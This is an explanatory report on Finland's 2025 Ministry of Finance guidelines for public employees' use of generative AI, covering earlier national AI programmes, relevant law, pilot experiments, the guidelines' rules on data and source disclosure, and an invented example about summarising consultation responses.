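# Finland's Ministry of Finance guidance on generative AI in public administration

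## The AI programmes, ethics guidance and laws behind the guidelines

Finland's Ministry of Finance published its non-binding "Guidelines on using generative artificial intelligence to support and assist work in public administration" in Finnish on 27 February 2025 and in English on 20 March. They cover public employees' use of generative AI at work. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or code.

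The law that already bound every official explains the guidelines better than Finland's national AI programmes and ethical advice do, although that work had by then gone on for more than seven years. The ministry's own documents contain rather little evidence that the guidelines were a continuation of it.

### Tekoälyaika and AuroraAI

Finland's first national AI programme, Tekoälyaika ("the age of artificial intelligence"), ran from 2017 to 2019. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, which led the programme, wrote in its final report that Finland was among the first countries to launch such a programme and that the aim was to make the country a leader in applying AI. The programme was primarily industrial policy. The steering group and secretariat discussed their progress using case studies from business and the views of a panel of AI professionals.

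Alongside the programme, the Government set out its position on ethics in a report to Parliament on information policy. The Swedish version, *Etisk informationspolitik i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder* (2018), is dated 5 December 2018 and has a Ministry of Finance reference number. The Finnish Government (2018) argued that AI's power to combine information creates entirely new ethical questions, and that countries compete over the conditions they can offer for using data. It argued that Finland and its EU partners could stand out in that competition by building on human rights, human-centredness and trust. The report thus treats ethics partly as a national selling point, and its argument concerns national policy, far removed from the daily work of individual officials.

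The Ministry of Finance was meanwhile planning AuroraAI, a network of public and private services. Its report on the network (Ministry of Finance, 2019) links to Tekoälyaika's web page. In the foreword, signed in March 2019, ministry officials Aleksi Kopponen and Niko Ruostetsaari invite readers to help build a human-centred society in the age of AI. Prime Minister Sanna Marin's government then promised to continue developing the network securely and in an ethically sustainable way. The resulting programme ran from 31 January 2020 to 31 December 2022.

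AuroraAI's organising idea was the "life event": a change in someone's circumstances that sends them to several authorities at once. In *Implementation of the national AuroraAI programme*, the Ministry of Finance described a model in which AI helps people and companies find the right services at the right time, across the boundaries between providers. Ruostetsaari (2023), in *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti*, the programme's final report, lists what came of it. The Digital and Population Data Services Agency built three core components:

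- a recommendation engine that suggests services to fit a user's situation
- a shared interface through which services can interact
- an account for managing the user's profile.

DigiFinland, a state development company, built chatbot technology and a questionnaire game. The programme also produced training and a working method for organisations that wanted to arrange their services around life events.

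The programme's ethics work is harder to assess. Its ethics group was closed, while the other theme groups worked in the open. The group met throughout the programme and may have advised on the components along the way, but its final report came too late to shape them, in December 2022, the programme's last month. The programme also worked with the University of Helsinki on its free online course on the ethics of AI, so that people could complete it in both Finnish and Swedish. The two builders began regular meetings on data protection in autumn 2021, well over a year after the programme started. The working assumption was that each organisation in the network would be responsible for its own handling of personal data.

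The programme ended on schedule and spent about €9.7 million of its €11.2 million budget. Roughly 85 per cent of the budget had gone to infrastructure and technical components. The Digital and Population Data Services Agency received a further €750,000 to maintain the core components in 2023. Demand was low, at least for DigiFinland's part. In early 2023 its order book for the AuroraAI products contained a chatbot for the National Police Board and a questionnaire game for the prison and probation service.

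Two consultancies, Owal Group and 4Front, independently evaluated the programme. According to Ruostetsaari, they found that it had delivered what was required and broadly met its goals, though the goals were so general that this was difficult to judge. They reported that many participants saw it as pioneering. They also found that it had started slowly, that few people outside the core group knew about the work, and that communication was too weak to get other organisations to adopt the results. Ruostetsaari had been with AuroraAI since at least 2019, so this is an insider's summary of the evaluation.

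### Advice for people who buy and build systems

Two pieces of ethical advice also preceded the 2025 guidelines or existed alongside them. One is the Ministry of Finance's own *Tekoälyn eettinen ohjeistus* ("ethical guidance on AI"). *Tekoälyn hallinta* (Hotti and Mäki, 2025), a State Treasury publication on governing AI, classes it as soft law, meaning texts that steer conduct without being legally enforceable. The publication lists it by title only, with no date, author or principles.

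The other is much better documented. On 14 November 2023 the Digital and Population Data Services Agency, which had built AuroraAI's core, published a guide called "Using AI responsibly" in Finnish, Swedish and English. The agency's announcement on the state service portal Suomi.fi, *Ethical reflection is necessary before using artificial intelligence* (2023), names chief specialist Marko Latvanen as the author. Latvanen said that organisations have to anticipate social, data protection and environmental risks when they take up AI. The guide was meant to help them assess their capabilities, organise ethical practices, involve citizens, prepare data policies and take account of legislation and security.

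The agency addresses the guide's front page, *Using AI responsibly*, to people in public administration who work with data, system development, information management or data protection, and to anyone else who is interested. People in these roles have some control over a system and can change a procurement contract, order an impact assessment or refuse to put a tool into service.

An official who uses a chatbot has no such control, because someone else chose the tool and a company trained the model. The official makes smaller decisions, such as whether to paste a letter into the chatbot, whether to believe its summary, and whether to tell a colleague where a paragraph came from. Advice on involving citizens in system design is sound, but it does not help with these decisions.

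The State Treasury's own model, which Hotti and Mäki describe, has separate guidance for people who use AI and staff who develop a system or bring one into service. Under its first three principles, anyone using AI should prefer the recommended tools, enter only public information unless the agency has decided otherwise, and check the output before passing it on. Staff who develop or introduce a system follow a procedure with forms for describing the use, classifying its risk and assessing its effect on data protection.

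### Do the 2025 guidelines continue this line?

JulkICT, the ministry's department for public-sector information technology, ran AuroraAI and also issued the 2025 memo on a survey of generative AI (Ministry of Finance, 2025). The memo grew out of the work of the cooperation group, a body of all the ministries that the Ministry of Finance had appointed the previous autumn. The link through JulkICT is real, but it is weak evidence of shared ideas, because the department would be expected to handle any work of this kind.

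Kopponen signed the 2019 foreword and was still presenting AuroraAI abroad in December 2021 as a special advisor at the ministry (Kopponen, 2021). He later became director of digital transformation at the City of Tampere, according to a conference biography from Efus, a European network on urban security. By 1 October 2025 he had returned as the cooperation group's new secretary-general, according to its minutes. The guidelines had been published seven months earlier, so his return cannot explain their content, but it may well matter for what the group does next.

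Hotti and Mäki record that Henriikka Tammes-Peters, Kopponen's predecessor as secretary-general, wrote the guidelines. Tammes-Peters' documented earlier work includes co-writing *Experiments with generative AI in public administration* (Penttilä, Holkko and colleagues, 2024).

The ministry's decision of 1 October 2024 appointing the cooperation group, *Ministeriöiden generatiivisen tekoälyn hyödyntämisen yhteistyöryhmän asettaminen* (2024), mentions neither AuroraAI nor the earlier ethical guidance. It traces the group to Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government programme and to an informal network that ministries had formed in October 2023 with support from Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund. AuroraAI's officials wrote about human-centredness and life events, whereas the 2024 decision says a good deal about productivity and about sharing lessons so that each organisation need not run every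 experiment itself. The ministry also left out AuroraAI when it described the guidelines to Parliament's Committee for the Future a year later, in *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen budjetin valmistelussa ja vaikutusten seurannassa* (2025).

One source, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies titled *Guidelines for the responsible use of generative AI* (2025), does assert a connection, describing work that "builds on experience such as the AuroraAI programme". However, that work consists of common guidelines from the Prime Minister's Office and coordination under the government's Digital Office. The entry also names the Ministry of Finance as the responsible organisation and dates the initiative from 2020 to 2022. Those are AuroraAI's years, and they hardly fit guidance on generative AI, which Finnish ministries began discussing together in late 2023. Perhaps somebody wrote the new text over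 an older AuroraAI entry. Either way, the entry cannot support a claim about the Ministry of Finance's guidelines.

Two other documents mention the earlier work but don't show that the 2025 guidelines grew out of it. Hotti's State Treasury slides, *Tekoälyn hallinta(malli)*, list the old ethical guidance and the 2025 guidelines side by side, but the list sorts texts by legal force and also includes the state's cloud policy. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* traces Tekoälyaika to a later strategy called Artificial Intelligence 4.0 and then to the Digital Compass, Finland's general digital roadmap of 2022.

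The remaining connections are a shared department, an official who arrived afterwards, and the themes of openness, responsibility and care with personal data, which appear in all the documents. The shared themes count for less as evidence of a connection because Finnish law imposes all three on public bodies, so any advice for officials would have covered much the same themes.

### The law an official already worked under

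Official liability (*virkavastuu*) underlies the rest of the framework. Under section 118 of the Constitution, Finnish officials are personally responsible for what they do, or fail to do, in office. In its 2025 memo to Parliament, the ministry applied this principle to generative AI, stating that officials remain responsible for the decisions and documents they prepare, whatever tool they used to write a text or make a calculation.

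Under the Act on the Openness of Government Activities of 1999, documents that an authority holds are public as a rule, and the authority may withhold them only on grounds in law. An official deciding what to type into a commercial service has to consider both confidential information, which the authority must keep secret by law, and the broader category of information that is not yet public, such as an unfinished draft. AI also makes openness harder to maintain. In *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen julkisessa hallinnossa ja yleissääntely* (2022), a memo on the need for AI legislation, the Ministry of Finance pointed out that an authority using bought-in technology may not understand how it works or possess the documents that would explain it. Vendors also want to protect their trade secrets.

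The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. An authority needs a legal basis for each use of such data and is responsible for what happens to it. Pasting a citizen's complaint into a chatbot counts as a use of personal data, even if the official only wants to shorten it. Article 22 allows an authority to make fully automated decisions about individuals only where the law permits them and provides safeguards.

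The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024 and applied in stages, classifies AI by how people use it. It bans some practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those used to decide who receives social benefits, a place in education or a residence permit. Most ordinary office use is not high-risk. Hotti and Mäki quote the guidelines as stating that AI support for a person drafting text is not high-risk, whatever the use case. That claim is sweeping, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task from the high-risk category, but not if they profile people in the Act's high-risk areas. The State Treasury relied on this exemption for a tool that works on its own case files.

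The AI Act also imposes transparency duties. Under one of them, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that checks and signs what it publishes will usually qualify for this exception, so the Act alone would seldom require it to label a text.

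Finland's provisions on automated administrative decisions date from 2023. Hotti and Mäki note that a procedure based on "processing rules" was added to the Act on Information Management in Public Administration that year. The ministry had explained the idea in its 2022 memo, based on the draft law. A processing rule describes in ordinary language which variables matter in a type of case, how each affects the handling, where a human steps in and how the outcome is reached. Officials derive the rules from legislation, then document and approve them before anyone turns them into code. Humans handle cases that call for individual discretion.

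The draft did not exclude AI by name, and the ministry thought that an AI system might in theory meet the conditions. But it judged that the draft would probably rule out self-learning systems, at least as long as they could change their own logic without human involvement. It also ruled out deciding a new case by statistical comparison with old ones, because the decision has to follow from legal rules. Both points again relate to official liability, because the officials who approve the rules must be able to understand them, and that is not always possible with a trained model.

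Chatbots that advise the public faced a similar obstacle. The draft required authorities to verify the content of advice beforehand, which excludes systems that compose their own answers. According to the minutes of the cooperation group's meeting on 26 February 2025, *Ministeriöiden generatiivisen tekoälyn hyödyntämisen yhteistyöryhmä* (2025), ministry official Antti Helin presented the ministry's plans to reform the rule, with a bill due in autumn 2026. The guidelines appeared the day after the meeting.

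None of this applied to an official who drafts a decision with a chatbot and then signs it. The ministry explained in 2022 that the special provisions on automation do not apply when a human checks and approves a decision, which leaves only the ordinary duties of good administration, such as giving reasons. The draft took no position on using AI to assist a human caseworker. But the ministry saw a risk in this use, because officials tend to trust an advisory system's suggestions, and a skewed suggestion can therefore influence a decision that is formally made by a human alone.

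## From experiments to guidelines, October 2023 to February 2025

The ministries' informal network on generative AI, which Sitra supported, first met in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Ministry of Finance's decision appointing the cooperation group, members wanted to share skills, lessons and use cases across ministries and to form a common view of how public administration should use the technology. They also wanted to keep discussing how Finland could develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They found that they had many of the same questions.

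In January 2024 the Ministry of Finance surveyed the ministries and the agencies under them about their experiments with generative AI and received 66 responses. The number of responses gives only a rough idea of how many experiments were under way. *Julkisen hallinnon generatiivisen tekoälyn kehitysprojektien kartoituskyselyn tulokset* (Yamaguchi 2025) mentions this survey as background to a larger one a year later.

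### Ten experiments

The ministry's report on experiments, by Penttilä and colleagues, came out on 20 September 2024. It covers ten experiments that public bodies started in 2023 and 2024. Five came from ministries, three from the City of Helsinki, and one each from the Digital and Population Data Services Agency and the City of Tampere. Penttilä and colleagues interviewed people about their own projects, asking about source material, language models, successes, difficulties, security and ethics. They call the sample narrow. Because the interviewees were describing their own work, the failures they admitted to are more convincing than the successes.

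The projects lasted about half a year on average, and most cost between €10,000 and €48,000. Private IT companies did the technical work in nine of the ten. The language model often came as part of the supplier's package and was usually one of OpenAI's.

The Prime Minister's Office tried using Poro, an open language model developed in Finland, for a time-consuming part of law drafting. After a ministry sends a draft law out for comment, an official has to summarise the replies. The office wanted the model to write the first version of that summary for the official to finish. Helena Kostin Mansi of the Prime Minister's Office described the method in Sitra's *Suomalaiset tekoälyratkaisut valtionhallinnon tehostajina* (2024), a set of slides from an event held four days after the report came out. The team gave Poro worked examples along with each task, a technique called few-shot prompting.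 The model had to condense the replies, judge whether each respondent supported the proposal and pick out the main changes they wanted. Where the replies had no fixed structure, the software compared each paragraph with the sections of the draft law to find which section it was about.

Penttilä and colleagues found the drafts satisfactory in structure and language but often wrong in content. Poro hallucinated, presenting false content as fact, and gave no references that officials could use to trace a statement back to a reply. Its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, was too small for the material. Kostin Mansi added that the model could not distinguish criticism of the existing law from criticism of the proposal. Such a mistake can make a supporter of a reform appear to be an opponent, and nobody would notice it from the summary alone. Kostin Mansi still saw clear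 potential, given a model with a large context window and access to current legislation and the full set of replies.

The Ministry of Transport and Communications had a similar experience with a chat tool for people who draft laws. Sitra paid for it and the consultancy Futurice built it in spring 2024, using Finnish language models. Officials tested it mainly on work to implement the EU's Data Act in Finland. The tool could draw on 20 Finnish acts, including the Criminal Code and the Data Protection Act. The terms of use of Finlex, the state's legal database, forbid copying the whole database, so a drafter might search for an act that the tool did not have. Penttilä and colleagues also found that some of the legal material was out of date.

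Tomi Paavola, who presented the results at Sitra's event, reported that the models could neither retrieve enough information at once nor hold a satisfactory conversation. The tool had not yet helped with the drafting itself. Paavola thought that drafters would gain more from software built around the stages of law drafting than from a personal chatbot, and that the ministries should use commercial models alongside Finnish ones until the Finnish ones improved. Paavola put the cost of developing an effective service and pursuing independence from foreign suppliers at €25 million to €150 million, at least 500 times the largest typical budget in the report.

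Both experiments relied on Finnish models with limited abilities, so they were a poor test of generative AI in general. HyvAI was a better test because it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The ministries responsible for health, the interior and finance wanted it to summarise and compare the reform programmes of Finland's wellbeing services counties, the regional bodies that run health and social care. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the model writes an answer based on them. The team used only public documents and checked that confidential parts of the counties' material stayed out. Answers included references to their sources. Managers were active at first, but lost interest once they realised how far the tool was from everyday use.

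Other officials were more positive. According to the cooperation group's minutes of 6 November 2024, a pilot on information for steering the same counties, probably HyvAI under another name, had produced promising results that spring, and the Ministry of Finance could now apply for funding to take it into production. The members were discussing that funding, so they were likely to be optimistic about the pilot.

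The tools that came closest to regular use did narrow tasks. The Ministry of Finance and Hansel, the state's procurement company, made a chatbot that answers questions using a handbook on public procurement. The demo took a few days' work, and by September 2024 anyone could use the chatbot, although its owners still called it a pilot. Users could sometimes get it to answer questions the handbook did not cover. In Helsinki, one team used OpenAI's models to sort open customer feedback by theme, assess its tone and translate messages from other languages. The team reported that this saved working time and improved the handling of feedback from people who do not write in Finnish, provided staff reviewed the results critically.

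### Obstacles and remaining needs

Hallucination was the most common problem. Penttilä and colleagues report it for almost all the experiments in one chapter and for all of them in the conclusions. Two weeks later, Pekka Abrahamsson, a professor of software engineering at Tampere University, told the cooperation group that RAG makes it possible to use language models without hallucination, according to the minutes of 3 October 2024. The experiments give little reason for this confidence, since at least two of the ten, HyvAI and Tampere's chatbot for staff questions, used RAG.

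Many of the remaining problems came from the source material. Public bodies keep their documents in separate systems and in formats that models process poorly, such as slides full of tables and images. Personal data was another problem. One Helsinki tool suggested follow-up measures after violent or threatening incidents in schools. Staff had no software to remove personal details from the incident reports, so they did it by hand, which they did not think they could continue in the long run. Despite this work, the suggestions were weak because the old reports described too few of the measures that staff had taken.

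About half the teams had too little time to train, test and improve their tools. Some had also had little discussion with their suppliers about how the technology worked. Penttilä and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a tool's errors, and they argue that the user is always responsible for what is done with the output. Finnish law already makes officials responsible in this way, even if the supplier has not explained the tool to them.

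Several teams thought production use was very distant, or even impossible with what they had built. Few had estimated what their tool would cost to run. These costs are easy to underestimate because a chatbot that keeps a conversation's history resends all of it to the model with every new question, so each exchange costs more than the last.

Most of the remaining needs listed in the report were organisational. Public bodies had to put their data in order, hire or train their own IT specialists, teach officials to use the tools and set up procedures for checking the output. The report questioned whether more experiments were needed, or whether the money should go into developing the ones that worked. Ministries had been paying different companies for tools that were largely the same apart from the source material, and some interviewees suggested a common base that each ministry could adapt.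 These findings have stayed relevant longer than those about the models, which were weak by later standards.

The report sets no rules for officials. Where it seems to, for example in saying that an AI tool's answer is only a draft and that someone must always verify it, it is repeating what the experimenters had stressed. A chapter on other countries notes that governments were increasingly publishing instructions for their officials. The United Kingdom had issued ten principles in January 2024, and Canada had a guide for its federal institutions. In Finland, the Prime Minister's Office had draft instructions.

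### Why the Ministry of Finance wrote the guidelines

The cooperation group succeeded the informal network on 1 October 2024, with Jarkko Levasma, the Ministry of Finance's ICT director, as its first chair. Its mandate is to build an overall picture of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI, collect and share lessons from pilots, and promote the technology as a way to raise productivity. Ministries can also consult it when they prepare national or EU legislation on the subject. Its aims include helping good practices emerge, but the appointment decision does not give it the task of issuing instructions.

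A wider network, open to agencies and municipalities, started at the same time. *Tiedoksi*, a letter of 4 October (Tammes-Peters, 2024), invited public bodies to send one or two people to monthly online meetings. More than 80 people came to the first meeting.

The idea of writing guidelines came up at the group's first meeting, on 3 October, a week before the responsible minister signed the decision appointing it. While sharing news from the ministries, members discussed an AI policy that the Prime Minister's Office had been preparing. The office had amended the policy after receiving comments that spring but had then taken it no further. According to the minutes, its approval would have made the group's work enormously easier. Members wondered whether they should write their own instructions if the policy remained stalled. They asked the secretariat to check whether it could combine all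 the existing instructions into one text that would assist officials rather than command them.

That request suited a group with no power to give orders. A binding text would probably also have needed high-level approval, which the Prime Minister's Office had not managed to get for its own policy. Some instructions already existed. At the November meeting, Jaakko Rastas of the Ministry of the Environment described an internal library of prompts and a digital team there whose job included writing recommendations and guidance. Without a common text, each ministry would presumably have kept writing its own.

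At the 6 November meeting, members put guidance among their top wishes in a shared whiteboard exercise, along with the conditions for common AI solutions and the sharing of experience. They later heard that the cooperation network would start preparing guidance on generative AI for central government. The minutes leave open whether the group or the ministry would publish it, and whether it would be a statement or guidance. Members also heard about a separate guide for organisations starting to adopt AI, produced by a cloud computing group at Valtori, the state's IT service centre.

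The text was ready less than four months later. The minutes of 26 February 2025 give its publication date as the next day, 27 February. The ministry itself published the text as guidelines, which settled the questions left open in November. The scope had also grown from central government to public administration, which in Finland includes the municipalities.

The stalled policy was very likely one reason why the ministry acted, although the November minutes announcing the drafting do not mention it. The ministry was also the obvious candidate because it chaired the group and supplied its secretary-general, Tammes-Peters, who had just worked on the report on experiments. The wider scope fitted the ministry's responsibilities too. Finnish Government slides dated 16 April 2025 list the Ministry of Finance as responsible for the use of AI in public administration, and the Prime Minister's Office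 as responsible for coordination and the use of AI within the Government itself (Valtioneuvosto, 2025).

### The Prime Minister's Office text and the date of the guidelines

The fate of the office's policy is less clear. The OECD's database entry, *Guidelines for the responsible use of generative AI*, credits the Prime Minister's Office with common guidelines and lists the work as complete and non-binding. Finland's national contact point added the entry in October 2025, a year after the cooperation group had heard that the policy was stuck. The office therefore appears to have finished the policy. It may have adopted the text as an internal instruction for the ministries, which would match the division of responsibilities in the Government's slides.

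But the entry has no link to any such text, and the office does not appear to have published one. The entry's dates and attribution are muddled, so whoever wrote it may have confused the office's text with the ministry's guidelines. The minutes show only that the office had a draft, revised it after comments and had not approved it by October 2024.

The Ministry of Finance dated its guidelines to February 2025 in a memo to Parliament's Committee for the Future. Some accounts wrongly give 2023 or 2024, but the ministries had only begun to meet in 2023, and drafting had still not started in November 2024. The mistake probably comes from the ministry's September 2024 report, which shares an author with the guidelines and covers experiments from those two years.

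## What the guidelines say on data protection, accountability and transparency

The provisions below come from the Ministry of Finance's own summary of the guidelines, in a two-page memo of 22 October 2025. The ministry's budget department wrote the memo in reply to Parliament's Committee for the Future and added its own views on using generative AI in budget work. According to the memo, the guidelines require officials to be open about the sources they use and forbid them to enter confidential, non-public or personal data into AI services. The point about official liability is the department's own statement of the law, and the liability would apply even if the guidelines left it out.

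### Addressees, status and encouraged uses

The guidelines are for anyone in public administration who uses generative AI as an aid in their own work. Municipalities, especially smaller ones, had hoped for instructions "from above" on what they may and should do with the technology, according to *Generatiivisen tekoälyn kehitysprojektit julkisessa hallinnossa* (2025), a set of slides on a survey from early 2025. In June 2025, the Ministry of Finance published a separate guide, *Making the most of AI in Finnish central government*, for people planning an organisation's first steps with AI.

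The guidelines are not binding in themselves. Hotti classes them as soft law, and they do not appear in *Ministry of Finance*, the legal database Finlex's list of the ministry's orders and instructions. That list includes even minor texts, such as a 2023 instruction on working in shared office space, so the ministry apparently gave the guidelines less formal weight than these.

The two rules are nevertheless worded as orders, and the one on data largely repeats existing law. An official who pastes a confidential document into a public chatbot would break secrecy law even without the guidelines. Much less existing law supports the rule on sources. An employer can also make advice binding on its own staff. For example, the small municipality of Rautalampi has a checklist for AI users, *Tarkistuslista tekoälyn käyttäjille*, under which officials and employees may use only the AI services that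 their employer has approved.

The ministry wanted people to use generative AI. Suomi.fi's *Weigh out the risks*, a page for people who develop public services, describes the guidelines as "pragmatic tips" and basic advice on avoiding risks. According to the memo, the guidelines present AI as a way to raise productivity in public services, in producing, organising and condensing information, and in automating processes. They describe generative AI as having significant potential in expert work that involves writing and analysing a lot of text.

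### Information that officials must keep out of AI services

The ban covers personal data, confidential information and the wider category of non-public information, which includes unfinished drafts. The categories overlap, and personal data includes information that is already public, such as a minister's name in a press release.

Taken literally, the ban on personal data would stop an official from asking a chatbot to shorten that press release, because the memo mentions no exception for published names. The ministry is very unlikely to have intended this.

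The ban on entering non-public information causes more trouble in daily work. The guidelines encourage the use of AI in work that produces a lot of text, but most such text is non-public while an official is writing it. An official may ask a chatbot for a first draft based on published material. But once the official adds the ministry's unannounced position, pasting the draft back in to polish the language would break the rule. Unless the ban has an exception for tools that the employer has approved, it rules out one of the most obvious uses of a chatbot.

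The budget department's explanation of the ban is also too narrow. It wrote that officials cannot enter the datasets behind estimates of employment effects into AI services "for data protection reasons". These datasets need a permit and may contain personal data as well as confidential and non-public information, some of it anonymised. But data protection law covers only information about identifiable people. Secrecy law and the terms of the permit are what protect a secret draft budget or properly anonymised statistics. The department was probably using the phrase loosely, but an official who took it literally might conclude that a secret document with no names in it is safe to paste into an AI service.

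### Approved tools and the cloud policy

The memo makes no exception for approved tools either. It mentions that the tools available to the Government are mostly general-purpose software such as Microsoft Copilot, so the budget department was presumably not thinking only of free online chatbots.

Other public bodies do distinguish between tools. The State Treasury can let its staff enter non-public information into an AI system. Hotti and Mäki report that the Treasury records whether each system has had a data protection impact assessment and a security assessment, and whether the data stay within the EU. Rautalampi's staff must find out whether they are using a public AI service or the organisation's own, and then follow the instructions for that service. Suomi.fi's *Guidelines for using artificial intelligence*, a separate set of checklists, also leaves each organisation to instruct its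 staff on which services are approved and how to use them safely.

The central government cloud policy matters because most chatbots are cloud services, which send what users type to a supplier's servers. The budget department lists the policy with the AI Act and the GDPR among the rules that govern generative AI. According to the OECD's *Central Government Guidelines on Cloud Policies* (2025), the ministry updated the non-binding policy in 2023. It makes cloud services that meet security and legal requirements the default choice for new systems.

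The draft that the ministry sent out for comment was more permissive than the ban in the memo. Nyman (2023), in *Valtionhallinnon pilvipalvelulinjauksien päivittäminen*, quotes it at length in a response for the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK). Under the draft, authorities could process four classes of information in a public cloud:

- public information
- confidential information without a security classification
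- personal data
- information in class IV, the lowest security class.

For all four, the authority had to put security, data protection and continuity measures in place and verify them, and its management had to make a risk-based decision to start using the service. This draft would not have barred personal data from an AI service that met these conditions, though the adopted wording may differ.

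The ban and the cloud policy are compatible if the ban covers decisions by individual officials and the policy covers decisions by the agency's management. An individual official cannot judge whether a supplier's service is safe, so a plain ban makes sense as the default. Management can make that judgement and then tell staff what they may enter into a particular tool, which is roughly how the State Treasury works. This seems the most sensible reading, though it is an inference, and it would also let officials use AI on their own drafts. The budget department had Copilot available but wrote as though no decision by management could help, or perhaps nobody had yet made one for the data it needed.

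Leaving the decision to each agency has drawbacks. CSC, Finland's IT centre for science, asked in *More precise instructions needed for deciding on the use of cloud services* for clearer instructions on risk assessment, so that responsibility would not fall on single agencies and all of them would apply the policy the same way. EK supported most of the draft but objected to the identical wording for the four classes. Nyman pointed out that public information needs less protection than personal data, but that public buyers had sometimes demanded the same level for both.

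EK also wanted encryption strong enough that the supplier could not read confidential data. Such encryption works well for stored files, but it protects an agency less when its staff use a chatbot, because a language model normally has to process text in readable form. An agency that approves a chatbot for confidential information therefore depends more on the supplier's contract and conduct than it would with ordinary cloud storage.

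### Official liability and the work of checking

Official liability stays with the official, even when a program writes the first draft of a text. If officials could pass part of the responsibility to a tool, a citizen harmed by a wrong decision might have nobody to hold accountable, because the tool's supplier owes that citizen no official duty.

The budget department argued that because the tools hallucinate and can give skewed results, an official must know what source material a tool has used to be sure that the material is correct. Checking that the output makes sense is not enough, since a chatbot's false statements usually read as smoothly as its true ones.

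How hard it is to check a chatbot's output depends on the task. An official who supplied the documents can compare the output with them. When the chatbot answered from its training alone, the official may have no document to check against and has to find an independent source for each claim that matters. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A summary that leaves out an objection may contain no false sentences, and the official will notice the gap only by reading the originals, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. The department acknowledged that checking limits the productivity gains.

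Requiring more care with a chatbot than with a spreadsheet or a colleague's note seems justified, at least for anything that affects a decision, because a chatbot lacks the safeguards of either. Officials use spreadsheets and notes every day without retracing every step, but they can inspect a spreadsheet's formulas, which give the same result each time, and a colleague who prepares a note is also answerable for it.

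Personal liability can also make officials too cautious. According to Nyman, officials responsible for cloud services had avoided accepting any deviations because they were unsure where their liability ended and what risks would remain. The same uncertainty could discourage a manager from approving an AI tool that has proper safeguards. Staff might then use public chatbots without telling anyone, which would be worse for data protection.

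### Disclosing sources

According to the memo's summary, the guidelines require officials to openly disclose the information sources they have used, with generative AI as with any other tool. The budget department warned that this may be difficult. Suppliers have not necessarily revealed their tools' methods and sources in detail, partly to protect trade secrets, so officials may lack the information they are supposed to disclose.

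The department is right about training data. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but an official cannot use it to find out which text a particular sentence is based on. The objection is weaker if "source" has its ordinary meaning, a document that a reader can open to check a claim. For example, an official who consults an expert does not list everything the expert has read.

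On this narrower meaning, an official can still disclose a good deal:

- the name and version of the tool, and the date of use
- the documents that the official gave it
- the task that the official set
- the parts of the text that came from the output
- the checks that someone made afterwards.

The supplier's secrecy then limits what officials can use more than what they can disclose. If a chatbot produces a figure and the official cannot find its source, the official should leave it out rather than add a note about the tool, because nobody can check the figure.

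An agency can also give the public a useful general explanation of how it uses AI, even when the supplier reveals nothing. It can draw on its answers to the State Treasury's form for describing a use case, which Hotti and Mäki reproduce. The form has questions about why the agency needs the system, what the system does in practice, what role humans play, and which tasks in the same work AI could do but the agency has chosen not to give it.

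This duty differs from the labelling duty in the AI Act, because a label shows that a machine generated a text but not where its figures came from. A text that a human has reviewed may be exempt from labelling and still need its sources under the guidelines. The memo does not make clear whether officials must mention the AI tool itself when every source is an ordinary document. There is little reason to leave it out, since mentioning it takes one sentence and warns the reader about likely errors.

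### An invented example: consultation responses and a letter

Suppose an official is preparing a bill on safety in public swimming pools. The ministry has published 60 consultation responses on its website, and the official wants a chatbot to summarise them. The ministry has not approved any AI tool for personal or confidential data.

The official begins with data protection. The 60 responses are already public, so the bans on confidential and non-public information do not apply, but they contain personal data. Six come from private individuals, and the organisations' responses carry signatures. EK's response on the cloud policy, for example, is signed by a director. The official sets the six aside to read without AI, deletes signatures and contact details from the other 54, and checks their text for names.

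The chatbot then reports that 38 of the 54 respondents support the bill, 10 oppose it and 6 take no position. The official will be responsible for these numbers, so she checks the summary against the responses. One respondent counted as an opponent is actually criticising the present law and wants the bill to go further. The Prime Minister's Office found the same kind of mistake when it tested Poro. The correct numbers are 39, 9 and 6. The chatbot has also left out a warning from several small municipalities about the cost of lifeguards, and the official puts it back.

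For transparency, the official adds a note to the summary. It lists the 60 responses and gives the tool's name and the date. It also states that the tool drafted the summary of 54 responses, that an official checked the draft against the originals, and that the official summarised the other six without AI.

Suppose an official wants to give a chatbot a letter from a named citizen whose child nearly drowned at a pool in a small town. The letter describes the child's injuries and treatment. Each of three facts is enough to keep it out of the chatbot: it contains personal data, it has not been published, and its information about the child's health is confidential.

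Deleting the name would not help much. Suomi.fi warns that a postcode alone can hint at who someone is, and that a combination of details can identify them. Here, the town and the accident would probably be enough for anyone who follows the local news. So the official reads the letter and writes two sentences about it by hand.

The official could still disclose the letter's contents to the supplier, along with a draft that is not yet public, by pasting the finished summary into the chatbot to improve the language. The official would be responsible for this, whatever the supplier had promised about deleting users' data. The official is also responsible for representing the letter fairly, which includes not presenting one accident as evidence that such accidents are common.

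The official then adds to the note that the summary also draws on a letter from a private individual, received outside the consultation and summarised without AI. The official leaves out the writer's name and the town, because the duty to disclose sources does not override the secrecy of health information. On the reading of the cloud policy given above, the official could perhaps have used an in-house tool for the letter if the ministry's management had cleared it for confidential personal data, though this would hardly have been worth the effort for two sentences.

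### The Danish and Swedish rules

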